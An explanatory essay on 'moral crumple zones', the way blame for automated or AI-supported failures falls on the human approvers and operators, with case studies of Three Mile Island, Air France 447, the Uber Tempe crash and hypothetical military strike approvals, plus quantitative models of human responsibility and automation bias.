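# Moral crumple zones in AI-supported military command: blame on humans who approve automated decisions

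## What a moral crumple zone is and where the idea came from

A moral crumple zone is a role in which a person takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term while studying accidents involving a nuclear power station, an airliner and self-driving cars. Commentators have since applied it to people, including military officers, who give final approval to what artificial intelligence (AI) has prepared.

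Suppose an officer in an operations centre has one minute to approve an air strike. A program has nominated a building as an enemy command post. Her screen shows the coordinates, an aerial photograph, a confidence score and the next nominations in the queue. She approves the strike. The building turns out to be civilian, and the approval has only her name on it.

The officer is the approver, the person whose consent the rules require before anyone carries out an AI-supported recommendation. The program is a decision aid, which selects, ranks or presents information, targets or plans for a human to decide on. In an AI-supported command chain, the program produces a recommendation from sensor data, intercepted messages and databases, and analysts may check it and add to it. The approver then accepts or rejects the recommendation, and other people carry it out if it is accepted. Before it reaches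 the officer, somebody else has chosen the data, set the threshold for what counts as a target and decided how much of the underlying evidence her screen will show.

The officer has the formal right to sign or refuse, but real authority also requires the knowledge, time, means and standing to change or stop the decision. The photograph may be two years old and carry no date. She may have nobody to call who knows the street, and she may need to give a written reason to refuse but only click to approve. Under those conditions her consent is ratification, because it adds little or nothing to what the program and its operators had already settled. Having only a minute does not by itself reduce her role to ratification. An officer who has watched the same street all morning can do a good deal in a minute, while one who has an hour but no source besides the program may still only ratify.

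Even an officer with good information may fail to use it because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a reprinted Financial Times column, describes drivers who followed their satellite navigation into rivers and students who followed a robot away from the fire exit in a simulated emergency. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of people let a semi-autonomous car run into an object on the road. These people were not choosing targets, so the examples don't show how often officers would make similar errors. However, the people in the Volvo experiment could see the object directly, while the officer has only her screen. The column adds that armed forces are compressing the "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to striking it, from hours to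 minutes or even seconds, which leaves her less time to check.

### Elish's comparison with the car

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, took the name from the part of a car's body that deforms in a collision to absorb the force. She had already posted the argument as a preprint of the same title (2016), and it grew out of work with Tim Hwang on the history of lawsuits over aircraft autopilots. While a car's crumple zone protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technical system. The operator takes the blame, and people go on thinking of the machine as sound and of the human as its faulty part.

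Elish writes that the human may come to bear the blame "accidentally or intentionally". She describes the limits that manufacturers and regulators set on autopilots as both a practical response and a shield against liability. No designer can foresee every situation, so the autopilot has to hand over to somebody, which also means that somebody other than the manufacturer is at the controls when things go badly. She therefore insists that the concept covers more than scapegoating. Scapegoating requires an accuser who picks someone to blame, but an operator can be in a moral crumple zone for years before any accident because of a division of labour that everyone involved thought reasonable. Finding no bad intent therefore does not show that there is no moral crumple zone.

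Elish argues that news coverage does much to shape whom the public blames. Reporters write in the first days, before investigators have finished, and often depend on statements from the organizations that own or regulate the system. The early story persists even after expert reports complicate it. Elish focuses on public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, and leaves aside theories of legal liability. She suggests that these perceptions may influence official reports and legal rules, but she does not trace that process in any one case.

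Under Elish's definition, calling a position a moral crumple zone also implies that the person in it had limited control. Readers can't tell that from headlines, because someone who receives all the blame may deserve all of it. Anyone applying the concept has to find out separately what the person knew and could have done, which is why the details of her two main cases matter so much.

### Three Mile Island

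On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at Three Mile Island, a power station in Pennsylvania, suffered a partial meltdown. In Elish's account, maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's own cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened to release pressure, both as designed, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. Backup pipes could not make up the loss because someone had mistakenly left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed whether these valves were open.

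The operators did not realize that they were losing water. They had no direct indicator of the coolant level and inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking the system had too much water, they shut off the pumps that the automatic safety system had started. The reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

Shutting off the pumps made the accident far worse. Elish does not deny this, but she objects to how the press used it. Two weeks after the accident, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error." An Associated Press story in May, under a similar headline, mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end.

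The official inquiry, chaired by John Kemeny, went much further into causes. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, in *The Need for Change* (1979), judged the operators' training greatly deficient and found that the written procedures could be read as calling for the actions they took. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. Thirteen months before the accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied the reactor's steam system, had warned that operators in a similar incident had mistakenly turned off the emergency cooling. He urged the company to send out clear instructions, but none went out. The commission agreed that the accident would have stayed small if the operators had left the cooling on, but said this did not explain the fundamental causes. It concluded that, given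 all these deficiencies, such an accident was "eventually inevitable".

Yet the commissioners also wrote in the same report that the equipment was good enough that, "except for human failures", the major accident would have been a minor incident. Elish quotes this sentence against the report and reads it as setting failing humans against functioning technology. In context, the sentence is closer to the commission's systemic findings than her quotation suggests. Just before it, the commissioners explain that "people-related" problems are faults in the whole system that manufactures, operates and regulates nuclear plants, and just after it they name the management and the regulator alongside the operators. The first formal finding of the President's Commission also lists human, institutional and mechanical failures together.

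The sentence was still easy to misread, because someone who reads it alone will think of the people at the control panel and not of a regulator's licensing staff. *Study blames "people-related problems" for TMI accident*, a news item from the American Institute of Physics, has the commission's phrase in its headline and the qualification only in the text below. Shortening the finding in this way was enough to shift blame onto the operators, whether or not anyone intended it. But Elish also points out that the first weeks of coverage relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and two of those three had their own conduct to answer for.

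### Air France 447

Thirty years later, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people aboard. The BEA, the French air accident investigation authority, reconstructed the flight from its recorders in its *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). At 2:10:05 a.m. the autopilot disconnected, followed by the automatic thrust control. Ice crystals had probably blocked the Pitot probes, the tubes that measure airspeed, and the speed shown on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Because the readings no longer agreed, the flight computers also switched to "alternate law", a mode in which the aircraft no longer prevents its pilots from stalling it. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift.

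The captain was resting, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. All the displays were showing airspeed again within about a minute, but by then the aircraft was outside the conditions in which it could fly. It hit the sea four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, and Elish grants that the pilots should have had the knowledge and the time to do it. The BEA's findings help to explain why they did not:

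- The computers had detected that the airspeeds disagreed, but no message in the cockpit clearly said so.
- Neither copilot had trained at high altitude in flying by hand or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
- The stall warning depended on readings that the system discarded whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots.

The stall warning went silent deep in the stall because its readings were no longer valid. When a copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back.

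Elish argues that certification standards left the pilots as the only part of the system that could be judged to have failed. Under the standards she describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. On flight 447, the automation received bad data and handed control to the pilots, as designed. The standards treat the autopilot as software and have no category for a handover that trained people cannot manage. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over it. In Elish's view, responsibility has stayed with the pilot even though control is now spread through the system.

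This part of the argument is weaker than it looks, because the certification guide that Elish cites is an American one for Part 23 aeroplanes, a class of small aircraft, and the A330 is a large airliner. The BEA provides better evidence for the same point. According to its report, the aircraft's safety model included a total loss of airspeed, on the assumption that the crew would quickly diagnose the failure and follow procedure. The investigators concluded that the accident exposed the limits of that assumption. They also recorded that the European regulator had studied earlier icing incidents and decided not to make new probes compulsory. Air France had its first aircraft with the replacement probes on 30 May, the day before flight 447 took off.

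American coverage of the report led with the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", and CNN did not mention the known problems with the probes until the second half of its story. But on 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter, overturning their 2023 acquittal. According to AFP's *Air France, Airbus Convicted Of Manslaughter In 2009 Paris-Rio Crash* (2026), the court held the two companies "solely and entirely responsible", Airbus for underestimating the sensor problem and not properly informing crews, and Air France for failing to train and inform its pilots. The presiding judge said of the crew that "nothing can be held against them". AP had earlier found that Airbus had known of problems with this type of probe since at least 2002, according to its *Brazilian grieving father says justice still missing* (2026). Both companies said they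 would appeal, as DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026) also reports, so the judgment is not final.

The ruling supports Elish's view that the pilots were carrying blame that belonged higher up, but it does not settle the case. It also shows that a moral crumple zone can be temporary, although the correction here took seventeen years. The word "solely" is hard to reconcile with the BEA's list of events, which includes inappropriate control inputs and a failure to recognise the stall. The court itself did not rule out that the pilots had made errors.

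### From the cockpit to the command post

Much of this also applies to the officer who has a minute to decide. Other people designed her display, and the rules name her as the decision-maker, as aviation law names the pilot. Her decision aid can also pass every test and still help to kill the wrong people. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply to AI a long-standing principle of safety engineering, that accidents can arise from the way components interact even when none of them has failed. They argue that many current approaches to AI safety confuse safety with better functioning and end up pushing responsibility onto front-line developers and users. In the officer's case, the image classifier may work to specification, the register of buildings may be as current as its contract requires, and the screen may show everything the customer asked for. An investigator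 looking for a broken part will then find none, and her approval will be the only step that looks like a mistake.

Her task, however, differs from the copilots'. A pilot takes over an aircraft already in flight, after alarms have signalled a problem, when doing nothing is dangerous. An approver consents to a recommendation. A false nomination looks like a correct one on the screen, so it triggers no alarm. But she can refuse it, and if she does, the building is usually not destroyed.

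It counts against her that she could have declined to approve what she could not verify, since she was not suddenly handed control in an emergency. This point is serious and will be decisive in some cases, but how much it matters depends on whether she could tell the bad nomination from the good ones. If she could not, her only safe policy was to refuse nearly everything, and an officer who did that would halt the system and probably not keep the post for long.

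The officer's knowledge is closer to that of the technicians in the Therac-25 case, which Elish offers as a counterexample. The Therac-25 was a computerised radiation therapy machine of the 1980s. A software error caused it to release radiation while indicating that it had delivered no dose, so technicians repeated the treatment and patients received massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing this apart from patients' reports of pain, and the blame went to the manufacturer. Elish thinks that timing helped them. Moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised event, but the overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, when months of inquiry had already traced the fault. A strike on a civilian building can be in the news the same day. The officer may therefore face the same kind of publicity as the reactor operators while knowing as little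 as the technicians did.

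## When blame on an approver is misplaced, and when it is deserved

Elish does not set out a formal test for a moral crumple zone, but her article contains most of the parts of one. On a reconstruction of her idea, an approver is in a moral crumple zone when four conditions hold:

1. People blame the approver for the failure.
2. The approver had little or no control over the failure, or did not know what was wrong and could not reasonably have known.
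3. Other people had more control over it.
4. Blaming the approver shields those people, or the system itself.

Blame, limited control, and the protection of the system at the operator's expense all come from Elish's definition. She mentions knowledge only in passing, when she describes operators with "limited knowledge, capacity, or control". In her discussion of self-driving cars, she adds that blaming drivers can hide others who "may possess equal if not greater control", but she does not make this a requirement.

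The rest of the test is a reconstruction. It treats a lack of knowledge as enough on its own, and it requires that somebody else had more control. Without the control requirement, the test would also cover accidents that nobody could have prevented, where blaming the approver is unfair but shields no one. The test also requires that the blame shield someone or something, which excludes cases where an inquiry blames an officer unfairly but blames her commander and the software's supplier just as harshly.

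### Control and knowledge

The idea that blame requires both control and knowledge goes back to Aristotle. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) defines control as being able, in practice, to choose not to cause the outcome. Someone acting under duress may fail this condition. The knowledge condition requires that the person was not acting in ignorance and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. Anyone who meets both conditions can fairly be asked for their reasons, but they deserve blame only if they also fell short of a duty or of the care that people can expect from one another. An officer who approves a lawful strike after completing every required check, knowing that bystanders may die, owes an explanation but may not deserve blame.

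Philosophers disagree about how much control blame requires. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), a standard source, John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza distinguish the power to do otherwise from guidance control, which a person has when she acts from her own capacity to recognise and respond to reasons. They argue that guidance control is enough for moral responsibility. Suppose that, unknown to the officer, headquarters would have ordered the strike even if she had refused. She approved it for her own reasons, so on their view she can be responsible for approving it, even though her refusal would not have saved the building. A test for moral crumple zones needs the stricter requirement that a different choice would have affected the outcome, because people are blaming her for the destroyed building and not only for a careless approval.

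Ignorance normally excuses a person, but not if she is to blame for being ignorant. Philosophers call this culpable ignorance. Devitt (2022), who writes about civilian harm caused by military teams of humans and AI, holds that a poorly informed person is blameworthy only if her own actions kept the relevant information from her. Taken literally, this would excuse an officer who never opened a file, because she took no action to keep the information away. It makes more sense to count omissions too. An approver is to blame for not knowing if she had a reason to look, could have looked and would have found what mattered.

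Whether ignorance is culpable often depends on what the person did earlier. An officer may have no way of finding out in the afternoon how old a photograph is. But if she skipped a briefing that morning on how to display the dates, she may be to blame for skipping it and for what followed. If nobody held such a briefing, she has no earlier lapse to be blamed for.

### Scapegoats, liability sinks and laundered agency

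A colonel would be scapegoating a duty officer if he knew that his own staff had dropped a clinic from the no-strike list but told reporters that the officer was to blame. This could happen even in a headquarters that used paper maps instead of AI.

An approver deserves blame for ordinary negligence. Porter and colleagues explain that in common-law countries, negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty. An officer who has ten minutes and a current no-strike list breaches her duty if she approves a strike without making the check her orders require. If the strike then hits a hospital on the list, it is fair to blame her for that. Devitt distinguishes negligence, where a person does not consider the probable harm, from recklessness, where the person can foresee it and does nothing.

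A liability sink concerns legal liability. The term is now common in discussions of medical AI, where a clinician who follows a program's wrong recommendation risks absorbing all of the liability even though the system was at fault. This happens partly because the nearest human is often the easiest person to sue. Porter and colleagues cite a study that advises health services to use only tools that present information, and none that make recommendations, until product liability law catches up. An army surgeon who trusts a faulty triage program could become the only defendant in a lawsuit while her colleagues and the newspapers blame the program. She would then be in a liability sink but not a moral crumple zone. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) uses "liability sink" more broadly, to cover operators who absorb blame as well.

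*Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, 2019) describes agency laundering, in which someone obscures their own responsibility for what happens by attributing a quality such as neutrality or accuracy to a technology. A general who wants more strikes might lower the score at which a building counts as a target, then tell reporters that an objective system chose the targets. Porter and colleagues reject any talk of transferring moral duties to AI in this way, because AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents. The general's manoeuvre can also create a moral crumple zone if reporters accept that the system is objective and then ask who approved the strike, because they will be told it was the duty officer.

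### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel as the safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last six seconds before the crash from the car's data and cameras. The times below come from its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

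| Seconds before impact | Software | Safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
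| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path and holds back braking for one second | Looks up at about one second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded her previous locations, so it could not correctly predict where she was going. Uber had added the one-second delay in braking to keep false alarms from making the car swerve or brake violently. The driver got no warning during that second. By the time it ended, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the car to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

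The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo regarded the two systems as incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road, assuming ideal sensors. Its braking system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

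Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards where she had put it. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's tablet just before the crash, but its data showed no interaction around that time. Streetlights lit the road, and she would have had a clear line of sight to Herzberg for at least 5.6 seconds. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

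The investigators also found that Uber's inadequate safety culture had contributed to the crash. The company's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. In the autumn of 2017 it cut the crew of each car from two people to one, partly so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's before the crash. Yet their few checks had caught 18 drivers breaking the company's phone rules in less than a year. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people stop watching a system because it usually works. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

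Prosecutors said in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable, according to Ryan and colleagues. In 2020 Vasquez faced a charge of negligent homicide, Shepardson reported for Reuters. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment on 28 July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). ABC15's *Backup driver in self driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that, under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation. Uber settled the family's civil claim out of court without admitting liability, so no court ruled on the company's part in the death.

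### Why her fault does not settle the matter

Whether Vasquez fails the second condition of the test, and so deserved the blame, depends on what people are blaming her for. Porter and colleagues base their analysis on the formula "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", which requires the occurrence to be specified. Vasquez met both the control and the knowledge conditions for failing to watch the road, because she controlled where she looked and company training had covered the ban on phones. She had no say in how the software tracked pedestrians, whether the Volvo's automatic braking stayed enabled or how many people sat in the car.

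Vasquez's power to prevent the death also did not reduce Uber's, because one party can have more control without another having less. An attentive driver would probably have saved Herzberg, and so would the Volvo's brakes in most simulations of the crash. Proving that Vasquez was at fault therefore does very little to settle whether anyone else was.

Uber had more control over the conditions that led to the crash, and it had months to use that control. After the crash, it changed its radar frequencies so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, put a second person back in each car and installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away. It could presumably have done at least some of this earlier. Uber also stopped delaying emergency braking and reported no increase in false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash,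 so the result does not show that the delay had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

It is harder to say who at Uber had this control. Ryan and colleagues list the company's weak risk analysis as a cause of the crash but hesitate to call it voluntary, because staff were under pressure to deliver and had reason not to speak up about safety. The control condition can excuse an engineer as well as a driver. An inquiry that shifts blame from the operator to people higher in the organization still has to find out what each of them could have done.

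The evidence is mixed on whether blaming Vasquez shielded the company. In the days after the crash, the Tempe police chief told a reporter that Uber would likely not be at fault (quoted in Elish), and the company never faced a criminal charge. However, Arizona's governor suspended its testing eight days after the crash, and the NTSB criticised it at length. The plea also brought Vasquez's conviction closer to what she had controlled, since she was convicted of exposing someone to a risk (endangerment) rather than of causing a death (homicide). Still, Porter and colleagues point out that she had certainly been negligent, but she alone carried criminal liability.

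The best reading is that Vasquez deserved blame for not watching the road and was also, at least in the criminal courts, in a moral crumple zone for the other causes of Herzberg's death. She could have prevented the death by looking up, so someone could object that she did not have "limited control" and that the term doesn't fit. But if the term covered only people who had done nothing wrong, it would also exclude the pilots of Air France 447, who on Elish's own account should have been able to recover from the stall.

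### Three approvers

The same distinctions apply to the officer who approved a strike on a civilian building. Suppose a drone crew had reported that morning that children were going in and out of it. The approver could be a captain, a major or a lieutenant, and in each case the log contains only a name, a time and an approval.

The captain never sees the report. The crew filed it on a network that her terminal cannot reach, and the staff who set up her display decided to leave such reports out. She has the formal right to refuse, but this nomination looks the same to her as the sound ones she approved earlier. She fails the knowledge condition through no fault of her own, and the people who designed her display had more control over the mistake. If the inquiry blames only her, it shields the designers, and all four conditions hold. If it also examines the display and criticises the people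 responsible for it, any blame that remains on her is still misplaced but no longer protects them. The verdict would change somewhat if she had known for months that drone reports were missing and had never told a superior who would have fixed the problem, because her ignorance would then be partly her own doing.

The major had the report on his screen, behind a tab with the building's number on it. He had ten minutes and no other nominations waiting, but he did not open it. His ignorance was culpable because he had the time, it was his job to look, and one click would have told him about the children. He therefore deserves blame for approving the strike. His excuse would be better if the tab had held two hundred reports, nearly all of them irrelevant. If the report had been so vague that a careful officer would have approved the strike anyway, he would still have been careless, but reading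 it would not have saved the building. He also had nothing to do with the error that put a civilian building on the target list. If the inquiry blames him for that too, he is in a similar position to Vasquez, at fault for one thing and also blamed for another.

The lieutenant reads the report, tells her colonel that the building looks like a home and asks him to hold the strike. He answers that the program's score is high enough and orders her to approve, which she does. Unlike the captain, she cannot plead ignorance, because she knew what was wrong. But she had little control over whether the strike went ahead, because the colonel could have put someone else at the terminal. If he keeps quiet about her objection and investigators see only her approval, blaming her for the strike protects him, and she is in a moral crumple zone for his decision. She may still be to blame for consenting. How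 much depends on what would have happened to her if she had refused, since the prospect of a bad performance review excuses far less than the threat of prison.

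## How much an approver contributes to a ratified decision

The captain, the major and the lieutenant each approved a single strike. An approver who reviews nominations all day also affects the overall results, depending on how many wrong nominations she stops and how many sound ones she rejects by mistake.

In a hypothetical example, a decision aid nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrongly. A hurried approver catches 5 per cent of the errors and rejects 1 per cent of the correct nominations, while a careful approver catches 70 per cent and rejects 5 per cent.

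| Approver | Wrong nominations stopped | Sound nominations stopped | Nominations passed | Wrong among those passed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 (10%) |
| Hurried | 5 | 9 | 986 | 95 (9.6%) |
| Careful | 70 | 45 | 885 | 30 (3.4%) |

The rules require the hurried approver's consent 1,000 times. She disagrees with the aid 14 times, and the aid is right in nine of those cases. The list she approves is almost as faulty as the one she received, but every strike on it now carries her name. The careful approver prevents 70 wrong strikes but also rejects 45 sound targets.

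Even the careful approver approves 30 wrong nominations. If one of them leads to a disaster, the log will contain the same approval the hurried approver would have left, so nobody can tell from a single wrong strike which kind of approver signed it. Her rejections would be better evidence, especially if somebody later checked how many were right.

If all 100 errors looked as convincing as the captain's bad nomination, more time would not help the hurried approver, because she could only reject nominations at random. If she rejected 115, as many as the careful approver does, she would remove about 11 or 12 errors, and 10 per cent of the remaining targets would still be wrong.

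### Measuring the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to put a number on a human's contribution. They measure causal responsibility, meaning how much the person influences outcomes, and leave moral blame aside. Their formula for the human share is:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Z is the outcome, for example whether a strike goes ahead, and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. The entropy of the outcome is one bit if strikes and refusals are equally likely, and zero if the outcome is certain. H(Z|Y) is the average uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the machine's output is known. The model assumes that this remaining uncertainty comes from the human.

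Suppose an aid recommends a strike in half of all cases and advises against one in the other half, and the approver follows it 98 per cent of the time in both directions. Strikes then go ahead in half of all cases, so the uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z), is one bit. Someone who predicts the outcome from the recommendation will be wrong only 2 per cent of the time. The remaining uncertainty is −0.98 log₂ 0.98 − 0.02 log₂ 0.02, or about 0.14 bits, so the human share is about 14 per cent. If the approver always follows the aid, the human share is zero.

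The ResQu score is an average over many decisions. Douer and Meyer contrast it with a measure by Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern that applies to one past event. Under that measure, a person's responsibility is 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that person's choice made the difference. An officer whose refusal would have stopped the strike scores 1, the maximum, because nothing else has to change. Her ResQu score can still be close to zero if she nearly always follows the aid.

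After an incident, people focus on the strike in question, so an approver who could have vetoed it will look decisive, however rarely she uses her veto. She may well meet the control condition for moral responsibility for that strike, since refusing would have prevented it. The case for excusing her then has to rest mainly on what she knew or could have found out.

Douer and Meyer also apply the model to a simplified weapon. A machine classifies each object it detects as a target or not, and a human decides whether to attack. The two observe different properties of the object, such as its appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The sensitivity of each is the distance, in standard deviations, between its average readings for targets and for non-targets. They assume the human is perfectly rational and knows how reliable the machine is.

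In the main example, where one object in five is a target, the human share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent once the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the human, and is close to zero when it is three times as sensitive. A human who is three times as sensitive as the machine is almost fully responsible. A rational person with poor information should follow a machine that has much better information, so the low shares do not come from laziness.

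The human share also depends on how the human and the machine's designers weigh different errors. With a machine three times as sensitive as the human, the human share rose from less than 10 per cent to between 40 and 50 per cent when the human applied a very different threshold for attacking. An officer who gives far more weight to civilian deaths than the designers did would have good reason to overrule even a very capable aid.

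Douer and Meyer conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be "misleading and futile". In their model, the human share is the same whether the operator must approve each attack or can only stop it, but the model leaves out time, which often separates the two in practice. The model also assumes that the operator has independent information, which can overstate the human share. An approver whose screen shows only the aid's own material may have none, and a rational person in that position would contribute nothing.

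The main limit of the measure is that random disagreement also raises the score, because the formula does not take into account whether the targets were real. An approver who ignored the aid and tossed a coin would score 100 per cent, since the recommendation would not help an observer predict the decision.

This measure can be misleading. Suppose the aid chose the 1,000 nominations from 10,000 buildings and nobody looks at the other 9,000. The hurried approver's share is then 2.3 per cent and the careful approver's is 11.9 per cent. But someone who rejects 115 nominations at random also scores 11.9 per cent, and a tenth of the targets she passes are still wrong. The score also depends on which cases are included. Over the 1,000 nominations alone, the aid's output never varies, so any approver who rejected even one would score 100 per cent.

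A low score can understate an approver's real authority, because it measures only how much she changed the decisions. An approver who investigates every nomination thoroughly and finds that the aid was right each time scores zero, even if she would have stopped a bad nomination. The score is therefore useful for spotting approvers who rarely affect decisions, but someone still has to find out why.

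### The dairy control room

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to an Israeli cheese factory. A sensor on each of the factory's 30 milk tanks signals when the tank is empty, and the control-room operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, a sensor short-circuits and signals that a tank is empty when it still holds milk. If the operator flushes that tank, the loss averages 5,040 shekels. The operator can instead climb a ladder and look inside the tank first, which takes 15 minutes and wastes 750 shekels if the signal was right.

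Only about one alarm in 4,000 is false. The operators estimated that they could tell from memory whether a tank held milk about 90 per cent of the time, which is far less accurate than the sensor. After an alarm, even if an operator believes that the tank is full, there is still a 99.8 per cent chance that it is empty. Flushing it then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, while going to look costs about 748. The cheapest policy is therefore always to obey the alarm, and an operator who does so has a human share of zero. Douer and colleagues calculated this for an ideal operator and did not measure what the real operators did.

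They then described a false alarm to five people at the factory, each with a different job. In the story, an operator obeys the alarm during a busy morning and ruins about 2,000 litres of milk. The control-room operator thought the person in the story bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held that person fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker mostly agreed with the supervisor. The researchers call these answers anecdotal because they had only one person from each job.

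The supervisor's reason deserves more attention than it gets. In the story, he had filled the tank half an hour earlier and thought the operator could have called to ask. The calculation allows only two choices, flushing the tank or climbing the ladder. A phone call would have cost much less than either, and a tank that normally lasts four hours is unlikely to be empty after thirty minutes. But the factory gets about 144 of these alarms a day, so an operator who called about each one would make nearly 4,000 calls to catch a single fault. Whether the operator contributed nothing depends on whether there was an easy way to notice that this alarm was unusual.

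The case for always complying with an aid is much weaker when the aid is wrong one time in ten. It makes nine sound nominations for every wrong one, so a check that reliably exposes errors is worth making if a wrong strike is more than nine times as bad as delaying a sound one. Few people would deny that a strike that kills a family in their home meets that threshold. An approver who has such a check available and skips it can't defend herself by arguing that the aid is usually right.

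### What people do with a faulty answer

People do not always use the means they have to catch an error. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning puzzles with an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The first price that comes to mind for the ball is ten cents, but the correct answer is five.

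In the first of their three experiments, 359 people each solved seven puzzles. A third worked alone, and the others could ask a chatbot built into the survey. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short, confident explanation. Participants could ignore the chatbot. The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. The third paid some participants for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right.

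The table gives the percentage of puzzles answered correctly.

| Experiment and condition | No chatbot | Accurate chatbot | Faulty chatbot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 45.8 | 71.0 | 31.5 |
| Second, no time limit* | 46.9 | 80.0 | 20.4 |
| Second, 30 seconds* | 32.6 | 71.3 | 12.1 |
| Third, no pay or feedback | 42.4 | 68.5 | 30.7 |
| Third, pay and feedback | 64.2 | 81.0 | 45.5 |

*In the second experiment, the two chatbot columns cover only people who used it for at least two puzzles.

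People in the first experiment consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about 80 per cent of the time. People with access to the chatbot were also more confident in their answers (77 out of 100, compared with 65 for those without it), even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", which means adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They regard it as broader than automation bias because the person stops deliberating altogether. But the experiments recorded only answers, so they cannot show whether people stopped deliberating. Many people would also have given the same wrong answer without the chatbot, so the 80 per cent overstates its influence. The drop from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent correct is better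 evidence of the harm, because the experiments randomised who had access to the chatbot and when it was wrong.

The time limit had little effect on deference. People who consulted a faulty chatbot followed it 72 per cent of the time under the limit and 75 per cent without it. They solved fewer puzzles correctly under the limit, but there was no reliable evidence that it made them worse at telling good advice from bad. Pay and feedback helped more, raising the rate at which people overrode faulty answers from 20 to 42 per cent and slightly increasing how often they followed accurate ones.

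If approvers behaved like the people in the third experiment, a list with 10 per cent wrong targets would still have 9.2 per cent wrong after their review. With pay and feedback, the figure would be 6.5 per cent. These numbers restate the puzzle results in terms of the earlier example and are not estimates for a command post.

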